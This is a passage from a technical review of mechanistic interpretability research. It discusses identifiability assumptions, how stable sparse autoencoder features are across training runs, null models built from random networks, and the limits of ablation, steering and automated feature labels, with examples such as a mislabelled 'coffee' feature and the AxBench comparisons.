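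These theorems don't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns arbitrary simulators. Other recent results suggest that identifying factors in more detail requires stronger assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) makes few assumptions about how the factors are distributed and identifies subspaces. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) also starts from a condition that identifies subspaces. To identify individual coordinates, it assumes that they are independent, or independent given a known variable such as the data's domain.

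### Which assumptions can researchers check in a trained network?

We can apply these theorems to a trained network by treating its activations as the observations and the unknown features behind them as the factors. Researchers have a great advantage over someone with a fixed collection of pictures because they can feed the network any input. For example, they can write two sentences that differ in a single word, or collect texts in 21 languages and use the language as the extra variable.

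| Assumption | Possible check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors are independent, perhaps given an extra variable | Measure the dependence between recovered features | Entangled features can pass |
| The extra variable changes the factors in enough ways | Compare recovered features across its values | Depends on the recovery being right |
| Few factors differ within a pair | Count the recovered features that change | The count depends on the chosen features |
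| Different factor values give different activations | Look for distinct feature settings with the same activations | Misses features nobody has found |
| Factors have perpendicular effects | Compute the derivatives of the learned decoder | Training may have forced this result |
| Every combination of factor values is possible | Search many inputs for missing combinations | A missing combination may only be rare |

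Most of these checks can refute an assumption but can't confirm it, because they use recovered features in place of the true ones. The joystick's u and v, for example, would pass the test for independence. Changing one word of the input may also change many features inside the network, so controlling the input doesn't guarantee that only a few factors changed.

The requirement that different factor values give different activations is a particular problem for sparse autoencoders. The dictionaries that Dhor and Chen trained on GPT-2 small had 3,072 entries for 768 activations. A linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 gives the same result for many different inputs, so the requirement can hold only if the features are restricted, for instance by allowing only a few to be active at once.

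Researchers can check for perpendicular effects most directly in a network that generates pictures from a code, because the network itself is the function from code to picture and they can compute its derivatives exactly. But finding perpendicular effects in the trained network would not show that the process behind its training pictures had them.

### One factor, reshuffled

Even if all the assumptions hold and each coordinate depends on exactly one generating factor, a person may be unable to interpret a coordinate. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of a coordinate that reshuffles the values of its factor.

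Let a dot appear in one of ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, and let a coordinate m take these values:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The coordinate m depends only on the dot's column. Moving the dot up or down or changing its size leaves m unchanged, so the representation is perfectly disentangled. But someone who has seen the values of m for columns 0 to 4 has no obvious way to predict its value for column 5, or to say what an increase in m means.

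Marconato and colleagues describe legibility in terms of naming coordinates. A person changes one factor, such as the dot's horizontal position, watches the network's coordinates, and tries to find the one that should be named after that factor. They call a representation aligned if it meets two conditions. Each coordinate must depend on only one factor that the person understands, and its average value must steadily rise or fall as that factor increases. They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The coordinate m meets the first condition but fails the second, so disentanglement doesn't entail alignment.

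Some identifiability theorems would rule out this kind of reshuffling. If a factor varies continuously over an interval, and both the simulator and the learned decoder are smooth and invertible, the map from factor to coordinate must be continuous and one-to-one, so it either always rises or always falls. This argument applies to the theorem about paired pictures. It doesn't apply to factors with discrete values, such as the kind of shape, or to some theorems that use an extra variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that some models of that type recover only the squares of the factors. For example, the square of a dot's distance from the centre line doesn't show whether the dot is on the left or the right.

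A steady rise is also not strictly necessary. The values of m in the table are the last digits of 7 times the column number, so a reader who notices the pattern can predict them all. The condition is best seen as a cautious way to ensure that someone can match a coordinate to a concept they already have.

A coordinate can equal its factor exactly and still be hard for people to understand. Marconato and colleagues point out that the factors behind an apple's ripe appearance are biological processes unfamiliar to most people, whereas "redness" is easy to understand but doesn't cause that appearance. Understanding also varies between people, since a doctor can use the concept "intraepithelial" but most patients can't. Marconato and colleagues therefore compare the network's coordinates with a particular person's concepts, using the same definition of alignment.

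### When the factors are correlated

Most benchmarks for disentanglement varied the factors independently. Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, observe that real-world factors rarely vary independently, and that nobody knew how the methods would perform when factors were correlated. They set up a large study that correlated pairs of factors in the training data.

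Correlated factors are a problem for methods that reward independent coordinates. Suppose a simulator draws cartoon people whose height and weight each have variance 1 and are correlated at 0.8. Coordinates equal to height and weight would be fully disentangled but strongly correlated. Their sum (overall size) and difference (build), each divided by √2, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of zero. If height and weight are jointly Gaussian, the sum and difference are exactly independent. Such a method would therefore score coordinates for size and build above the simulator's own factors.

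A person might well find "overall size" easier to use than height and weight, so this representation remains legible even though it doesn't match the generating factors. However, it gives misleading predictions about changes. The simulator can make a figure taller without changing its weight, but doing so alters both coordinates.

Height and weight can be separate factors even though they are correlated. Marconato and colleagues define factors as disentangled if forcibly changing one leaves the others unchanged, and note that a common cause can still make such factors correlated. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, though a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Their theorem allows for this correlation, provided that every combination is possible. The extra-variable approach can also handle some correlations. If height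 and weight are correlated only because the data mix children with adults, they may be independent within each age group. A correlation that remains within every group violates the approach's assumption that the factors are independent there.

### Is it enough to identify the concepts people ask about?

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They think recovering every factor behind the data is too ambitious and usually unnecessary. A user who cares about three concepts needs to recover only those three, and the rest of the representation can remain ambiguous.

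Rajendran and colleagues start from evidence that networks often represent concepts linearly. Let Z be the hidden representation of an input. A simple concept is a vector a, and its value for that input is a·Z. For example, if a represents redness, all pictures that contain red of intensity b satisfy a·Z = b, so their representations lie on a flat slice through the space. Rajendran and colleagues don't assume that Z contains the true causes of the data, and they don't restrict how its coordinates are correlated.

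The extra information comes from filtered collections of data. For example, a researcher might start with pictures of all kinds of objects, then make further collections by selecting for particular concepts, such as a set of dark red objects. The selection may be noisy. Under the theorem, the value of each chosen concept can then be identified up to order, scale and a constant shift. Under mild assumptions, n simple concepts require only n + 2 collections, whereas most earlier guarantees required about as many collections as Z has dimensions. With three concepts and 1,000 dimensions, that means five collections instead of about 1,000.

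This result comes closer than the others to giving interpretable features. Each recovered value is a scaled and shifted copy of the true one, so it rises or falls steadily with the concept. The concept also has a known name, because a person chose the filter. That may be all someone needs to measure or adjust a known property of a network. Rajendran and colleagues applied the idea to the language model LLaMA, assuming that it already represents truthfulness linearly. An existing method makes the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to its activations, and they replaced the vector with a matrix. They report better results on TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, but describe the experiments as preliminary.

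However, the direction's label is accurate only if people selected answers for the property it names. If they meant to select truthful answers but actually selected confident ones, the theorem applies to confidence, and the recovered direction will measure confidence despite being labeled "truthfulness". Uniqueness does not prevent this error, because confidence would be just as identifiable as truthfulness. To detect it, researchers would have to test the direction on answers that are confident and false.

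The approach also can't find concepts that nobody chose in advance. Rajendran and colleagues explain that the data contain no information about directions outside the chosen concepts, because the filters never vary them. This limitation matters much more to researchers who decompose a network to find out what it has learned than to a user with a fixed list of questions. These researchers have no filtered collections for the unknown features, so they would have to rely on one of the other assumptions, or find the features first and test their meaning afterwards.

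## Would the same features appear in another run, or in an untrained network?

A researcher can test a feature by repeating the analysis in three ways. Refitting the decomposition to the same network from a new random start shows whether the feature depends on where the algorithm began. Changing the text sample or the number of parts in the decomposition shows whether the feature depends on those choices. Retraining the network from new random weights shows whether the feature comes from the task and the data or is specific to one network.

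If a feature disappears when researchers refit the decomposition to the same network, the network alone did not determine it. A feature can be real and still disappear when they retrain the network, because two networks can do the same task in different ways. The evidence from retraining is mixed. The digit eigenvectors were similar across runs, but the two copies of Pythia-160M matched better as whole spaces than axis by axis. Most research on repeated fits keeps the network fixed.

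### Unique on paper

A decomposition that is unique in theory can still vary between runs if the fit is only approximate. Suppose viewer 1's ratings rise by 1% at weekends, instead of doubling, while viewer 2's stay the same. The two viewers are still the only exact CP decomposition with two terms. But a model in which both viewers' ratings rise by 0.5% misses only about 0.001% of the sum of squared ratings, and in that model M can be any invertible matrix. An algorithm that stops after reproducing 99.99% of the data could therefore return the two viewers, the general level and the difference in taste, or many other pairs.

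Choosing too few terms can also destroy uniqueness. Suppose viewer 1 watches only film 1, on weekdays, viewer 2 watches only film 2, at weekends, and each gives their film a rating of 1. With zeros everywhere else, two terms fit these data exactly and uniquely. A single term can describe either viewer with the same error, and no other single term does better. Two runs limited to one term could therefore both find a best answer and have nothing in common. Choosing too many terms causes a different problem, because an analyst could split one term in two, as with the amino acid.

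### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders always fit approximately, and nobody knows the right number of entries for a language model. Researchers use them because they suspect that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at once. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder weights W turn the activation x into a long list of numbers, and σ sets most of them to zero to give the code z. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D and b to make x̂ close to x. In the common TopK version, σ keeps the k largest numbers. An older version sets negative numbers to zero and adds an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute values in z.

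Sparsity can make a dictionary unique even when it has many more entries than the activation has numbers. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from classical dictionary learning to show this. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two codes with at most k active entries produce the same activation. For a suitable set of examples, any two such dictionaries that reproduce the examples exactly are the same, except for the order and scale of their entries.

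For a dictionary of d entries with k active in each example, the theorem uses a set of examples whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k entries from d. This comes to 940,800 examples for 16 entries with 3 active, and more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 entries with 40 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, and Song and colleagues came close to recovering a 16-entry dictionary from 50,000 simulated examples. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which is a bigger obstacle because autoencoders trained on language models don't achieve it.

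### Why one study found 42% agreement and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

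Separate autoencoder runs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their dictionary entries. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, they shared only 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the others.

Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also paired the entries of two dictionaries, but used only the decoder vectors and reported the average absolute cosine similarity, which was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M.

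| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Activations from Pythia-160M | Output of the sixth feedforward layer | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Measure | Share of entries that pass the threshold | Average similarity |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

The two results use different measures, which could explain part of the gap between them. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the entries would pass the 0.7 threshold. The measures probably don't explain the whole gap, though. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so a 42% pass rate would be surprisingly low for their dictionaries unless many pairs fell just short of 0.7 or failed the encoder test.

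Dictionary size probably accounts for some of the rest, because Paulo and Belrose found that agreement was lower for larger dictionaries. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of autoencoder and reported the ones with the highest agreement over three runs, so an untuned autoencoder may score below their 0.80. The difference in training text would have the opposite effect, because longer training increased agreement and Song and colleagues used much less text.

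The studies also disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found that TopK did better on Pythia. Differences in the models and the tuning could both explain the disagreement. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that few comparisons between designs have rigorously accounted for variation between seeds.

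An average similarity is also hard to interpret without a chance baseline. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score about 0.14 after the best pairing, so 0.80 is far above chance. But two random sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. In the 16-entry simulation, which used 8 dimensions, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and the L1 version scored 0.63, which is barely above chance.

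### Which entries come back?

Common features are generally more stable across runs than rare ones. In the Pythia dictionaries that Song and colleagues trained, entries that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest entries were the least likely to be shared, but many frequently active entries had no counterpart in another run either.

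When a dictionary is the wrong size, agreement between runs can be a poor guide to accuracy. Song and colleagues simulated data with 80 true features and trained autoencoders with 160 entries. The best matches for the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The autoencoders had recovered nearly all of the features, but their spare entries differed from run to run. With 800 true features and only 80 entries, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

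Entries that appear in only one run can also be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe entries from their text examples, then tested how well each description predicted where the entry would be active. Descriptions scored higher on average for entries that appeared in more runs, but many entries that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although the closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

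Groups of entries may be more reproducible than single entries. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes, although broader clusters of related meanings may be more consistent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Papadimitriou and colleagues that found groups of features to be remarkably stable across runs. This is consistent with the result for the bilinear autoencoders, whose entries differed but spanned largely the same subspaces.

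Agreement between subspaces is informative only if they are small relative to the space that contains them. A dictionary of 32,768 entries will normally span all 768 dimensions of Pythia's activations, and so will any other dictionary of that size, even a random one. The bilinear autoencoders didn't have this problem because they operated in a much larger space. For an ordinary autoencoder, researchers would have to compare small groups of entries, such as those that form the circle of weekdays.

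Chen and colleagues instead try to stabilise individual entries with a new training algorithm, which adjusts each entry's threshold so that it activates at a suitable rate. They prove that a version of the algorithm recovers every underlying feature when the data follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative weights. The guarantee covers a real language model only if its activations meet these assumptions. They also report that the algorithm produced more consistent features than TopK on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

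### Stable dictionaries, unstable codes

Two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and still describe the same activation differently. Let a dictionary contain the entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with two active at a time. Then

(1.4, 1.4) = 1.4(1, 0) + 1.4(0, 1) = (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8).

One encoder could activate the first two entries and another the last two, and both would reproduce the activation exactly. Someone reading the codes would conclude that different features were present.

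In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a similar construction to prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses the ambiguous entries can be replaced by another with the same guaranteed accuracy that activates different entries on some inputs. They therefore call an autoencoder nearly identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from differences in order and sign.

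Their condition for this limits how much entries that occur in practice can overlap. Take any two independent inputs and list every entry that is active on at least one of them. For every code z that uses only those entries, the condition requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of z and δ is small. If two codes on those entries produced the same activation, D would turn their difference into zero, and the left-hand inequality would fail for any δ below 1. In the example, the difference between the codes is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). Its squares sum to 5.92, but Dz is zero.

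The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of entries, which is impractical to check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues cover only combinations that arise from the data, so they can estimate how well a trained autoencoder meets the condition. If two autoencoders meet it and reproduce almost every activation with a small error, their dictionaries and codes must be close. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the error does. The entries must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. (After the paper's acceptance, a computer-assisted check of the proof showed that the assumption about strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.)

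They then made three changes to the TopK autoencoder. First, they let codes be negative, as earlier researchers had proposed, so that one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. Second, they added a penalty that pushes entries likely to be active together towards right angles, and called this version iSAE. Third, they replaced the single encoder step with five steps that refine the code, and called the result iSAE-ME.

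On simulated data with 4,096 independently chosen features, the full method was almost perfectly stable. The overlap between the active entries of two runs, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997. The results on layer 12 of Pythia-160M were quite different:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active entries |
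|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The TopK row confirms that a fairly stable dictionary can have unstable codes. Each autoencoder had 40 active entries at a time, and an overlap of 0.398 means two runs agreed on about 23 of them. Allowing negative codes raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty then lowered it to about 28, and the full method did slightly worse than the original TopK autoencoder, although it had the smallest reconstruction error.

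The penalty helped more on DINOv2, a vision model, where it increased the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The five-step encoder lowered stability there too. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, which is plausible because the same encoder did so well on simulated data. For language models, however, the best evidence of greater stability comes from negative codes, not from the condition in the theorem.

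Greater stability did not make the entries better at detecting known concepts. On a test that uses a few entries to predict labels such as a text's topic, all four autoencoders scored between 0.906 and 0.909. The most stable one scored lowest, though by a tiny margin. The other downstream tests measured how well the autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions and how selective an effect removing entries had on separate classifiers. None measured whether a person could describe an entry or predict its activity, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether stability improves legibility.

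Song and colleagues had a language model write a description of each entry and rate the similarity of paired entries' descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the least similar pairs of entries and 8.3 for the most similar. We would expect this if similar entries respond to similar text, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, because the same wrong description given twice would also score 10.

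### Features in untrained networks

Repeating an analysis can't show whether a feature depends on what the network learned. Testing that requires a null model, a comparison case in which researchers should not find meaningful features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used networks with random weights as null models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input).

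They also included a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, which should make interpretation impossible.

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen entries. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from each description whether the marks showed where the entry was active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low.

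Random networks can produce interpretable features because they preserve some of the structure of their input. Every occurrence of "lion" has the same embedding in a random network, so an autoencoder can easily learn a feature that responds to "lion", and the description "the word lion" will predict its activity well. More generally, if an input is x = Dz with a sparse code z, multiplying it by any random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code but a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that a random nonlinear network may make its inputs look sparser, but they leave open whether this matters more than the preserved structure.

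The result shows that a high score is poor evidence that training produced a feature. It does not show that the descriptions were wrong, because the features they describe are legible. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if entries came to represent more abstract things. In randomised networks, entries generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

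Two earlier studies found that trained networks did clearly better than random ones. Bricken and colleagues found this in the automated scores for a one-layer transformer, which is consistent with the larger gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and already has its own word. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single input symbol represents it. This suggests that a random network is a harder baseline to beat when the input already consists of meaningful units.

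### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version fixed the dictionary entries at their random starting directions throughout training, and another did the same to the encoder vectors. A milder version let each dictionary entry move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more.

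On Gemma-2-2B, the milder version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and it did as well or better on a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving others unchanged. But a similarity of 0.8 allows an entry to turn about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. The milder version can therefore still learn a good deal, so its success is weaker evidence against the tests than it first appears.

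The stricter versions are better null models, and they did worse on some measures. For one type of autoencoder, a fixed dictionary explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after ordinary training. On the editing test, fixed dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But in one setting, a fixed random dictionary matched the trained one, at 0.70, when the task was to find a single entry that predicted a labelled concept. There were more than 73,000 entries, so some will predict almost any concept by chance.

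The milder version also suggests one reason dictionaries differ between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that entries in ordinary autoencoders stay near their random starting directions after the error has stopped falling quickly. Suppose two entries start at right angles to each other and both turn 37 degrees towards the same feature, which is at right angles to both starting directions. Their similarity is then only 0.36, so Paulo and Belrose would not count them as shared. Nobody has shown that this accounts for much of the disagreement, but low agreement may sometimes reflect incomplete learning.

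Simulated data provide a more direct check because researchers know the true features. They show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features that occurred at very different frequencies. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all of those were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

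### Errors that repeat

Repeated fits and null models rule out different mistakes. A feature that returns from many random starts is unlikely to be an accident of one start. If it is also absent from suitable random networks, it probably depends on what the network learned. The detector for "lion" could easily return from many random starts but also appear in random networks. It could still be important, since a trained language model also needs to distinguish between words.

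A feature can pass both tests and still be wrong, because a consistent error also repeats, as Harshman pointed out about factors in psychology. Barez and colleagues describe a common distortion called feature absorption. For example, an entry seems to detect words that start with "s" but doesn't activate on "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed that case. The sparsity rule encourages this by penalizing two active entries more than one. A new seed doesn't change the rule, so the entry could miss the same words in every run. A random network might contain no general detector for first letters, so the flawed entry could pass that test too.

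## Does the network use the feature, and is its description right?

Whether a feature is interpretable and whether the network uses it are separate questions, so researchers need two kinds of test. They change the feature and watch the output to find out whether the network uses it. They check its description by using it to predict the feature's activity on inputs that weren't used to write the description.

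### Removing, scaling and swapping a feature

Suppose a feature has the direction d and an activity z on some input, so that it contributes zd to the activation x. Researchers commonly intervene in three ways:

- removing the feature (ablation) replaces x with x − zd, or sets z to its average value instead of zero;
- scaling multiplies z by a chosen number, and a variant called steering adds a fixed amount αd whether or not the feature was active;
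- swapping (patching) replaces z with its value z′ on a different input, which gives x + (z′ − z)d.

Removing a feature shows whether the output depended on it for that input. Scaling it shows whether the output changes steadily as the feature gets stronger. Swapping its value for another tests a more specific claim. For example, Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's place on the weekday circle to see whether the answer changed to match.

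Editing a feature through a sparse autoencoder can change more than that feature, because the autoencoder reconstructs x imperfectly. Passing on the edited reconstruction would alter the output even if z stayed the same. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit.

Almost any edit changes the output a little, so researchers need to compare the effect of editing a feature with that of other edits that change the same number of directions and have the same length. Otherwise, a feature with an activity of 10 will look more important than a random direction moved by 1, because removing the feature is an edit ten times as long.

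Random directions are the easiest baseline to beat, because removing 8 of them from a 768-dimensional activation takes away, on average, only about 1% of its squared length. Principal components are harder to beat, and they outperformed the identifiable modes in the GPT-2 circuit test. The modes would have looked much better if they had been compared only with random directions. A rival decomposition of the same activations or weights is harder still to beat, since other axes in the weekday plane, for example, would do just as well.

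### How an intervention can mislead

Suppose two networks compute the same two internal coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every real input. The later layers of the first network compute x₂, and those of the second compute x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂). Both networks output x₂ on every real input, but adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the output by 0 in the first network and by 5 in the second.

No number of observations of real activations and outputs could reveal this difference. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this more generally. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which activations on real inputs never vary, the observations are compatible with any effect, positive or negative, for a broad class of possible networks.

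The example also shows how an intervention can mislead. If X is 2 and the analyst removes x₁ from the second network, the output falls from 2 to −8. The analyst might conclude that the network relies heavily on x₁, but the effect comes from a mismatch between x₁ and x₂ that no real input produces. Changing both coordinates together by 1 changes the output by 1 in either network. Swapping x₁ alone would keep it within its usual range but create the same kind of mismatch.

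*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes steering a feature that responds to the word "primary" while the model continued "She saw a". Moderate steering had no clear effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

Even when steering stays within a harmless range, the test can be uninformative. An earlier study found that steering 29 features with coefficients between −5 and 5 barely affected a model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that the features may have been harmless because they had little effect on anything.

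An effect measured at one strength may not hold at another. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict what a small push along a feature would do. When they increased the push to the feature's highest observed activity, they still predicted the direction of the effect correctly in nearly all cases. At five times that activity, the prediction was off by more than half its size for most features.

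Removal can also make a feature look less important than it is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. They compare this with findings in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it disrupts singing only temporarily. Neither result alone shows what the region does, because the rest of the brain also responds to the intervention.

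### Testing a description on near misses

People usually write a feature's description by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A fair test of the description uses new texts, including some that should not activate the feature if the description is right. The most useful of these are near misses, which resemble the described concept without being examples of it.

Suppose a feature responds to every word that begins with "coff", and someone labels it "coffee". In a test on 100 passages about coffee and 100 random passages, the label would probably be right every time, because random passages rarely mention coffins. If 50 of the random passages were about coffins, the label would be wrong on all 50 and its accuracy would fall to 75%, even though the feature is the same. Researchers should also test passages that activate the feature weakly, because a feature may respond strongly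 to one thing and weakly to several others.

Ronge and colleagues found a real feature of this kind in January 2026. They used published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and descriptions written by another language model. They began with a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which mostly behaved as described. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to sentences more closely related to it, but missed terms such as "ristretto". When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

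Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, which it normally continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model avoided that word and used related words such as "casket".

The intervention worked, so the feature affects the output, but the label was wrong. Tests that used only sentences about drinks could easily have missed the error, because suppressing "coff" would also suppress "coffee". Researchers often confirm a label by steering, but steering can support a label only if the test includes prompts on which a rival label would lead to a different prediction. A corrected label would need new tests too. If the feature represents the token "coff", for example, it should also respond to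 "coffer", provided the model splits that word in the same way.

Ronge and colleagues report similar errors for other features. One with a label about exposure to hazards and influential experiences also responded to "exposure" in photography, and one labelled "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor". They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the study doesn't show how common it is. They note that an error like the "exposure" one could mean that the label is poor or that the feature combines several concepts.

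### AxBench and its replies

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on a larger scale, comparing sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods on Gemma-2 language models. In the detection task, a method had to score texts containing a concept higher than texts without it, including some that used one of the concept's words in another sense. The measure is again the probability of a correct ranking, so guessing gives 0.5.

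Autoencoder features scored 0.695, higher than principal components (0.652) but lower than a classifier that only counted the words in the text (0.914). They also scored lower than the difference in means (0.942), a direction found by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

In AxBench's steering task, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while the method pushed it towards a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The difference in means scored 0.239, autoencoder features 0.165 and principal components 0.105.

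These results are strong evidence against choosing an autoencoder feature by its published label and expecting it to detect or control the concept, but weaker evidence about the features themselves. The difference in means used labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder feature was chosen by a label that might be wrong, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for "coff" might still be a good feature even though it would detect coffee poorly. The success of word counting also means that many of the concepts can be recognised from vocabulary alone, so a high detection score wouldn't show that a feature represents anything more abstract.

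Arad and colleagues replied that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. They distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output. To classify a feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. They then take the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, and the input score is the share of these that appear on the list. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and measure the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list.

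Few features scored highly on both measures. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A feature for "hair" in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair. Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering, but keeping random sets of the same size did not. The table compares their AxBench scores with those Wu and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights.

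| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, the unfiltered features already scored 0.387 when Arad and colleagues steered them, so the filter accounts for about a quarter of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. At layer 20 it accounts for about 70%. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the other methods were tested on all of them.

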